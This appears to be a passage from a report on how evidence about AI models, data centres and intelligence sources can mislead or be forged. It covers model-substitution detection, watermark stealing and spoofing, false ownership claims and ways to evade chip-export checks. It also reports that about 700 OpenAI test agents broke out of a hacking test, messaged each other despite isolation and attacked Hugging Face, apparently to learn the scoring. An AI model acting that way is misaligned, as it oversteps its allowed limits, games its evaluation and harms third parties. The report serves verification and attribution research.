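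The fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, including those where the model's medical score fell sharply. Those services may have changed Gemini's settings or used a different model that the test could not distinguish from it. Another service seemed to replace GPT-4o-mini with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but when the researchers tested Qwen separately, it scored 42.9% on a set of science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. Test scores alone therefore cannot establish whether a service has substituted another model.

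Zhang and colleagues measured the fingerprint test's error rates on six services they built, three honest and three that secretly used another model. The test wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. If 100 out of 1,000 services secretly used another model, the test would flag 95 of them and 27 of the 900 honest services, so a flagged service would have a 78% chance of being guilty. That is a good reason to investigate but a weak basis for a diplomatic accusation. The error rates would probably be higher against an operator who had studied the test, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a match supports a model's identity without proving it.

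Commercial cheats replace good models with worse ones to save money. A government trying to impress a rival would instead present a better model as its own, as in the demonstrations that secretly relay questions to another developer's model. This substitution would not cause the drop in performance that exposes many resellers, so investigators would have to recognise the better model by its style.

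### How one model picks up another's fingerprint

A model's style also depends on the conversation it joins. Tian studied what happens when a reseller answers the first part of a conversation with the model the customer paid for and then switches to a cheaper one. The cheaper model receives the whole conversation so far and tends to continue in the same style.

Tian started with 200 real requests from users and built conversations of eight exchanges around them, with the switch usually after the fourth. A detection program then examined the substitute's first reply. Tian set the program to reject roughly 5% of replies from the genuine model:

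| Genuine model | Substitute | Detected in its own conversation | Detected after taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | DeepSeek | 97% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet | MiniMax | 97% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

The effect was large when the genuine model was Claude Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, but small when it was OpenAI's Sol. Extra training on switched conversations improved detection of DeepSeek from 72% to 83%. It did not improve detection of MiniMax, which the program had not been trained on, so an investigator would need to guess in advance which model might be substituted.

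The substitutes were imitating style rather than copying sentences. When another model reworded the earlier replies, much of the effect disappeared. When Tian had the replies rewritten in the style of a third model, the substitute's next answer became more like that third model. This makes framing more realistic, because a model can acquire a misleading fingerprint without being retrained.

Direct questions can avoid this problem, but they can also implicate honest providers. When asked for a random number, models strongly favor certain answers, and this pattern exposed every substitute, even in the middle of a conversation. But the genuine models' answers also changed with the length of the conversation. Google's Gemma usually chose 3 as a random digit in new conversations and 7 in long ones. An investigator who compared answers from long conversations with answers from new ones would have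 accused honest providers of substituting another model, every time for Gemma and in 28% of long conversations for Claude Sonnet.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, works like a police identity parade. At each stage of the suspicious conversation, the investigator sends the same history to the official model and collects, say, four replies. If the suspicious reply comes from the same model, it has a one in five chance of looking the least typical of the five. The chance of this happening four times in a row is 1 in 625. LINEUP combines the rankings from several stages in a similar way. After four stages, it detected 81% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged honest providers 5.6% of the time, at a cost of about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet.

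LINEUP would be much less useful after an attack. The investigator needs the whole conversation, but may have only a piece of malicious code. The official replies also have to be recent, because developers keep changing their services. In an earlier run where the official replies came two to four days late, the method rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations. If an intelligence service recovers a conversation months later, the developer may have withdrawn the model.

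### False evidence against an innocent developer

Some developers add watermarks to recognise their models' text. A typical watermark makes certain words slightly more frequent. Readers do not notice, but a program that knows the pattern can detect it in a long enough passage.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) found in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that an outsider could learn to imitate a watermark just by using the model through its API. For less than $50, they could add a convincing watermark to other text and remove the watermark from the model's own text. They succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, against designs that researchers had considered safe.

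A watermark is good evidence only if nobody has a motive to forge it. Suppose a detector finds the watermark in 95% of texts from the developer's model and 1% of ordinary texts. The detector is then 95 times as likely to find it in a text from the model as in an ordinary one. But if a forger can imitate the watermark 80% of the time, the detector is only about 1.2 times as likely to find it in a genuine text as in a forgery (0.95 / 0.8). Framing a developer this way hardly requires an expensive government laboratory.

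A forger may be able to edit watermarked text instead of imitating the watermark's pattern. Developers want watermarks to survive small edits, since otherwise anyone could remove them by changing a few words. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) points out that such watermarks also survive edits that change the meaning. Altering a single word can make an entire answer false and leave the watermark in place. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which an attack turns a model's praise into harsh criticism, and proposes a watermark designed to resist such attacks.

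A developer can prove that an answer is genuine by digitally signing it with a secret key, because nobody without the key can produce a valid signature for an altered text. But any edit makes the signature invalid, so a text without a valid signature could be either a forgery or a genuine answer in which someone corrected a comma. The developer would therefore still struggle to prove that an unsigned text was forged.

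Forgers who imitate a watermark sometimes leave traces. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) identifies such traces in text from forgers who had learned the watermark's pattern from examples. This helps against simpler attacks, but a government that had stolen the secret key would not need to learn from examples, so its forgeries might not contain the same traces.

False accusations are possible even when investigators test the model itself instead of its text. Some methods for detecting a stolen model let the owner choose unusual questions in advance and record the answers. If a suspect model gives the same answers, the owner presents this as evidence of theft. Liu and Zhang (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a dishonest accuser could choose questions that made models look stolen when they weren't. Their false claims always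 succeeded against the schemes that fit their general description of these methods, and also worked on Amazon's commercial image recognition service, Rekognition.

*FIT-Print* (2025) tested three such methods and found the same weakness. After the attack, the innocent models looked about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more similar. The paper proposes a more restrictive fingerprint that is harder to match by accident or on purpose. A simpler precaution is to have a neutral examiner choose the questions, since the accuser's advantage comes from preparing them. These experiments show that a match can be worthless when the accuser controls the test, but not how often anyone has made a false claim in practice.

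### American and Chinese accusations of copying

Disputes over model identity have already become diplomatic. Most concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. The American government treats some of these cases as theft by China.

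The accusations began with DeepSeek. Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security, and a White House adviser later claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek said its V3 model learned from ordinary web pages and that it had not intentionally used OpenAI's synthetic data. Both accounts could be partly true, because if ordinary web pages contain many answers from ChatGPT, a developer can train on them without meaning to.

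In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made similar complaints, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). When the White House took up the accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", Lawfare reports.

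The dispute became more specific in July, after Moonshot released a powerful model, Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable, one of Anthropic's best models. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection (NDTV, *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot denied it, according to Antena 3's version of a CNN report, and a Chinese government spokesman credited the country's progress to "self-reliance" (Gokce, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*, 2026).

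The public's one piece of evidence was that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. A screenshot spread online, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that this happened in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Repeated tests are more convincing than a screenshot, which anyone could fake or select. But even a frequent mistake can be ambiguous evidence, as DeepSeek's use of ChatGPT's name shows.

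Suppose K3 had an 80% chance of regularly using Claude's name if Moonshot had trained it directly on Claude's answers, and a 40% chance if it had only picked up such answers from the internet. An observer who initially put the probability of deliberate distillation at 50% would raise it to 67% after seeing K3 regularly use the name. The observer still couldn't tell from the name whether the answers came from Fable or an older Claude model. One pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV made the unconfirmed claim that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to contribute much.

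Moonshot also promised to publish K3's weights, and The Insider suggested that these might clarify where the model came from. Weights can reveal that a company has altered and renamed someone else's model. They are less useful here because distillation trains one model on another's answers, so K3 could have learned from Fable without containing any of Fable's weights.

In September, three American agencies named six Chinese companies and listed the American models that each had allegedly targeted. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies also disputed DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that the figure left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. If they are right, the low figure was a partly misleading guide to what DeepSeek could achieve independently. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation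 as the core of the companies' strategy.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless. It also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and claimed that some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry disputed whether the practice is wrong at least as much as whether it happened. But distilling a model that its developer has published for anyone to use is different from using thousands of false accounts, and the ministry did not explain the accounts in its reply.

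Anthropic then made an accusation closer to model substitution, that Moonshot had secretly forwarded users' questions from its Kimi chatbot to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which cites Bloomberg, describes nearly 300,000 such requests in one case and 5,380 fictitious accounts, most of them linked to Singapore and Japan. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot also used the answers to train Kimi.

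If that is true, the access records were the best evidence because they contained the forwarded questions, but they were also a target for deception, since the account details pointed to the wrong countries. Outsiders cannot inspect most of these records, so they have to trust Anthropic's count and the way it linked the accounts to Moonshot. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and its government has a political interest.

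If Kimi's users saved their conversations, investigators could independently check Anthropic's logs against the time and wording of the users' questions. Anthropic could have invented the logs, but it could not easily have made them match private conversations on thousands of strangers' computers. A match would establish that the questions reached Claude, even if the answers' fingerprints had become too old to test.

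### Blaming someone else for an AI attack

Investigators of an attack by an AI system need to know who gave the system its instructions, as well as which model was used. Genuine evidence about the model can mislead them about the attacker. Anyone can download the Chinese model Kimi K3 and run it on their own machines, so a third country could use it to attack the United States. Every fingerprint test might correctly identify the model, even though no one in China was involved.

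An analyst who understands this should give the fingerprint little weight. Suppose Chinese government hackers would use K3 in 30% of their attacks and other attackers would use it in 20%. An analyst who had put the chance of Chinese government responsibility at 40% would raise it only to 50% after identifying the model as K3. Leaders who assume that the attacker comes from the same country as the model could draw a much stronger conclusion, and the forger would not have had to fake any technical evidence.

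A model that runs only on its developer's servers leaves investigators more evidence, because the attacker needs an account and the developer can log each request and when it was made. In November 2025, Anthropic drew on the activity it could see to announce that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. Critics complained that its public report lacked the technical details, such as network addresses and code samples, that other security teams would need to check the claim.

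The criticism applies more to Anthropic's claim about which government was responsible than to its description of what Claude did. A developer is well placed to know how its own model was used, and announcing that hackers had misused Claude was not obviously good publicity. But the requests do not identify the government behind an account, and attackers can write in a foreign language, keep another country's office hours and pay through intermediaries. Outsiders had little chance to judge whether Anthropic had ruled out such tricks.

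An attack may also have no human attacker. Intruders broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source. The agents had gone beyond a test of their hacking skills.

A victim that wanted to retaliate during that week could easily have chosen the wrong target. Hugging Face could examine the damage to its own systems, but OpenAI had the evidence that connected the attack to a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those private records showed how the agents had cooperated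 and suggested that their motive was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI looked for the source and published what it found. A military laboratory in the same position could have classified the records and let suspicion fall on another country. Without a leak or a successful spy, investigators might never have learned that the attack began as a test.

After the incident, a state that deliberately attacks a rival could also claim that its AI agents had escaped during an exercise, and the rival could no longer dismiss this as absurd. The state might offer forged messages from the agents as proof. An AI system could quickly write 70,000 plausible messages, but they would have to match the victim's records of when each intrusion happened and what it accessed. The forger would have to steal those records or reconstruct them without seeing them.

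## Data centres, chips and spending as evidence

An AI system can write thousands of false messages in an afternoon, but a large data centre takes years and billions of dollars to build, usually in view of foreign satellites. Outsiders can estimate how much electricity a site uses, how many chips that could power, and how large a model the chips could train. Each estimate depends on the one before it, and analysts can go wrong at every step even if nobody is trying to deceive them.

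### What outsiders can observe

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks 96 AI data centres whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Cooling units are an especially useful sign because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes chillers powerful enough to protect billions of dollars' worth of equipment as hard to hide.

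Analysts can estimate a building's capacity by counting its cooling units. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Epoch AI calculated from these that the building could remove 210.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

It is harder to tell whether a finished building is working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, one building there had cooling towers but no visible water vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI doubted it was fully operational. By May, coloured blurs on the fans suggested they were turning, and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI then counted the building as operational.

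Budgets and hiring provide further clues. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek's job advertisements boasted of access to tens of thousands of chips. A company can easily exaggerate its chip supply in an advertisement, but the people it hires will find out.

Public lists of data centres are far from complete. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A site's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist.

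### From electricity to a possible model

Two formulas connect a site's electricity supply to the amount of computing it can do:

number of chips = site power / power per chip

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a developer achieves in practice. Suppose a site draws 100 MW and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the cooling. That is enough power for about 71,000 chips. If each can perform 10^15 operations a second and the developer achieves 40% utilisation for 90 days, the total is about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. Utilisation of 20% would give 1.1 × 10^26, and 50% would give 2.8 × 10^26.

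Both chip figures are too low for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each, but that figure comes from a server's data sheet and leaves out the building's cooling. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, then 20% to 40% for cooling and other overheads. With those additions, each chip needs 1.8 to 2.1 kW, so the site could power only 48,000 to 56,000 H100s.

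The H100 is also faster than the example assumes. It can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes developers use for most of the largest training runs. With 50,000 H100s and 40% utilisation, the site would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s, about 20 times as many as the example site.

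Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the model's weights) for each token of text. A common rule of thumb, the Chinchilla rule, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer following this rule could use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. It could also divide the computing among many smaller models. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.9 × 10^24 operations, so the site could do about 100 training runs of that size.

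### How honest evidence can mislead

Analysts may misjudge a site's power if they misidentify its cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and estimated that the building used 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for its size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power, the power that the computing equipment uses, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a true value of roughly 71 to 140 MW.

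Specialists can also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI found Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach 1 GW, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders cannot easily work out why, because SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes.

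Even a perfect measurement of power leaves the type of chip uncertain. Epoch AI often infers it from which chips the owner was buying at the time. The Huawei campus and the site in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* illustrate how much this matters:

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity in H100s | Capacity per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 84,000 |
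| Huawei Horinger, 2028 projection | 351 MW | 141,000 | 40,000 |
| Google Omaha, 2028 projection | 395 MW | 904,000 | 229,000 |

For the same power, Google's site has nearly twice the computing capacity of Huawei's now and could have almost six times as much in 2028. The difference in useful work may be even larger, because developers may achieve less of the Chinese chips' peak speed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and prone to bugs.

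The site may not be used to train a model at all. If the owner of the 50,000 H100s used 70% of the chips' time to answer customers' questions, only about 0.9 × 10^26 operations would be left for training, but the building would look much the same from above. The site could also be used for work unrelated to language models. DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, which uses them for trading. At Horinger, one of the three zones lacks the cooling that AI chips would need. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative.

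### What a decoy would cost

A government that wanted to exaggerate its computing power could build a data centre and leave out the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per GW of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A working site with 100 MW of IT power would cost about $3.8 billion, and the same site without servers and networks about $1.2 billion. The government could imitate the chips' heat with 100 MW of electric heaters, which would cost about $70 million a year to run at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

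A decoy data centre without chips costs about a third as much as a real one. If the government bought the chips and left them idle, it would save only the cost of electricity. It could also start using them at any time, so its rivals would be right to count them as part of its computing capacity.

A government may be able to distort estimates of its computing capacity without building anything, by publishing a false occupancy rate for a real site. Epoch AI reduces its estimates for Horinger's buildings because only about 76% of the racks in the wider area reportedly hold equipment. If the true figure were 38%, the campus would have half the estimated capacity.

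Decoys are most tempting for a government that has money but cannot buy enough chips, though analysts may be able to detect them because of that shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. If China claimed to match American computing power with Huawei's chips alone, analysts could reject the claim without inspecting any data centres.

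Hiding a working site requires the forger to falsify the same records in the opposite direction:

| Record | To make an empty site look active | To hide a working site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Invent purchases that fit the manufacturer's output | Conceal where real chips went |
| Electricity | Use the power or falsify the grid's records | Disguise the demand or generate power secretly |
| Heat | Run heaters and cooling equipment | Release the heat somewhere inconspicuous |
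| Staff | Keep employees quiet about the missing chips | Keep engineers quiet about the site |
| AI products | Explain why no new model appears | Keep new models secret |

A government may control its own electricity company, but it cannot easily alter a foreign manufacturer's accounts or satellite images that a rival already holds.

### Where a government could hide chips

Large data centres need so much electricity that their power lines can reveal them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power. But a smelter could also disguise a data centre, since a large power line running to it would look normal. A government could also avoid needing such lines by generating electricity on site.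 Naval reactors can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater data centre could support a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, under demanding conditions. Few factories make suitable pressure vessels, and analysts can track the ships that lay power cables, so the best chance of detecting a site is during construction. Hiding the chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be easier, though the finished site might also be easier to find.

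Several small data centres would be harder to notice than one large one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a medium-sized data centre uses electricity much like a large hospital, a hotel or a refrigerated warehouse. A government could divide 100 MW among 50 sites of 2 MW each, but it would need more staff and fast connections between the sites to train one large model. A rival could search electricity companies' records only if the companies cooperated, which is unlikely in a hostile country.

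A government's purchases may be easier to detect than its data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a classified government project will probably have obtained its chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that data centres also need many other specialised components, whose suppliers keep records, but accepts that well-hidden sites with strong security would be hard to find.

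### Fake servers and checks on chip exports

American prosecutors allege that smugglers have used fake hardware to hide where real chips went. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants allegedly sent huge numbers of these servers to China and displayed thousands of non-working replicas in their place. They allegedly used the replicas for an audit by the manufacturer, then prepared some again for a US Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

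One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A government could fill a decoy data centre with similar replicas, and could probably make better ones.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines how the Commerce Department could check where exported chips are, who has them and what they do. Switching on a chip and requesting a cryptographic response is a stronger check than reading its serial number, because each modern AI chip contains a unique secret key that a replica would lack.

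A remote version of this check measures how long the chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the owner can send the signal by a longer route. If the checker assumes normal internet speeds of only 100 km per millisecond, the owner could also use a private fibre line to make a chip 1,000 km away appear to be 500 km away. The method also fails if an adversary takes over the server, and it cannot track chips that haven't been installed yet.

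Another method is to ask the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If the owner has secretly moved 10% of the chips abroad and cannot return them in time, a request for 30 chips has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%. Embassy staff would still have to check that the returned chips were genuine.

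Finding out what the chips are used for is harder. A cloud company could use its billing records and the formula above to calculate how many operations each customer has used. That could show whether a customer had enough computing power for a large training run, but a customer could avoid attention by splitting the work among several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, but they expect sophisticated actors to get around this check by using front companies.

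These checks could help expose a false claim to have American chips, or make it harder to build a hidden stockpile. They would not help with Huawei chips that never leave China, and they depend partly on information from exporters and owners. Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of how effective the checks are come from judgement rather than testing.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's costs

DeepSeek's claim about the cost of V3 was narrower than many people assumed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the company trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and used 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into its R1 reasoning model cost a further $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of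 DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek's stated chip time is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used the model's size and standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours, close to the stated figure. This supports the claim about a single training run but does not show how many other runs DeepSeek needed first.

Training runs other than the final one can use a lot of computing. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly published model, describes one stage in which the developers tried four values of a single training setting, using 256 chips for each. If they kept only the best version, three-quarters of that computing went into versions they discarded, and a figure for the final run alone would leave it out.

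Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100, the H800 and the less powerful H20, and estimated that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That is nearly 290 times the stated cost of V3, but the two figures are compatible. The V3 figure is the notional rent for a training run, while the $1.6 billion is the price of all the servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer used for many purposes. The 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would be only about 4% of the estimated 50,000.

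The dispute about which chips DeepSeek owned is harder to settle. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that American officials accused the company of obtaining "large volumes" of H100s after the United States had restricted their export. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older chip that the United States had also restricted. But High-Flyer had invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the restrictions, so this admission is not evidence of smuggling.

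Another estimate came later from a leaked transcript, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is quoted as saying that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips in May 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, also reported on it, but the two articles are not independent evidence because they cover the same leak.

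The transcript may be consistent with the earlier estimate. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the remaining 30,000 chips were H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's peak speed, all the chips together would equal about 24,500 H100s. A forger or a careless journalist could make the company's resources seem more than twice as large by reporting the number of chips without their type.

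### How far compute is a guide to capability

Large amounts of compute are expensive to fake, and a government that claims an enormous training run can expect rivals to ask where it found the chips and electricity. But compute is only loosely related to capability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, about 11 times V3's chip time. Llama performed about as well as V3 or worse, so an analyst who ranked the two models by compute would have wrongly put Llama ahead.

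Better algorithms also make old comparisons unreliable. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, and say that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the factor could be ten. At a factor of four, a developer would need only a sixteenth as much compute after two years. An error of 1.4 times in a site's power is minor by comparison, so better satellite images would do little to narrow an estimate of what a secret model could do.

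This uncertainty makes it hard to prove that a country is weak in AI, because a country with small data centres could still have a capable model. The AI Frontiers commentary on deterrence made a similar objection to relying on visible hardware. A government that exaggerates its capabilities can also explain its lack of chips by saying that its methods are unusually efficient. DeepSeek's claim was easier to believe because the company published V3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could test the model, although nobody outside the company could check how much it had cost.

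## Forged documents, planted sources and impersonated leaders

An analyst who doubts a claim about a data centre can order another satellite image or recalculate the site's power supply. With a leaked memo or a defector's story about a secret project, there may be no physical evidence to check. Its value depends on whether it really came from the supposed source and whether that person was in a position to know. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American intelligence agencies made serious mistakes on both points, although some of their staff had noticed the problems.

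### The Niger uranium documents

The Niger documents described a sale of 500 tons of uranium to Iraq, which would have suggested that Iraq was trying to build nuclear weapons again. A foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about the sale in late 2001 and early 2002, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. One report supposedly contained the agreement's "verbatim text". The reports fitted earlier information that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was planning a trip to Niger.

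An Iraqi official did visit Niger in February 1999, and Iraq later suggested that this visit had given rise to the story. Anyone who checked would have found that the visit took place, which made the contract seem more plausible but didn't show that it existed.

In February 2002, after Vice President Dick Cheney asked about the contract, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to check it. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such sale and would have known if there had been one. But he also recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted the sale because it thought any country trying to move so much uranium would probably be caught, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*.

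In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the documents themselves to the American embassy in Rome. The State Department's bureau soon told other agencies that it seriously doubted they were genuine. It also passed them to a part of the CIA that neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters, because they had arrived through embassy channels. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for several months. In the meantime they kept answering senior officials' questions using the original reports, without mentioning the doubts.

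On 13 January 2003, a State Department analyst wrote that the uranium agreement was probably a hoax. One of the accompanying papers bore the same embassy stamps as the uranium papers and described a joint military campaign that included both Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other for most of the 1980s. Two weeks later, President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

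The United States gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, in February. The inspectors compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* records. The forger had misspelled words, given officials the wrong titles and cited an outdated law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

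Four days later, the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the inspectors' conclusion and said the United States had raised concerns about the documents when it handed them over. In April, the CIA withdrew its three original reports after concluding that all three came from the forged papers. A Senate committee criticised the agency for obtaining and examining the documents so late, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*.

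The forged uranium papers were crude, and the agencies had people who could recognise them as fakes. The forgery was not exposed sooner because the analysts answering the questions did not have the papers and did not pass on the doubts of those who did. But fewer people inside the government believed it than its later fame suggests. In the agencies' joint estimate of October 2002, the main evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was a purchase of aluminium tubes, and only the Energy Department relied on the uranium story to support its conclusion.

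Nobody has publicly established who made the documents. The FBI concluded after a two-year investigation that they were "more likely part of a criminal scheme for financial gain" than an attempt to influence American policy, according to CBS News' *FBI: Niger Documents 'Fraudulent'* (2005). Italian officials identified Rocco Martino, a former informant for Italy's secret service, as the source of the documents. The service's chief denied that it had helped distribute them. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, declined to endorse the FBI's conclusion until he knew how thorough the investigation had been.

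### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer with the code name Curveball did much more to mislead the agencies. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories, and between January 2000 and September 2001 the Americans circulated almost 100 reports of what he said. The estimate of October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, based largely on his account. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

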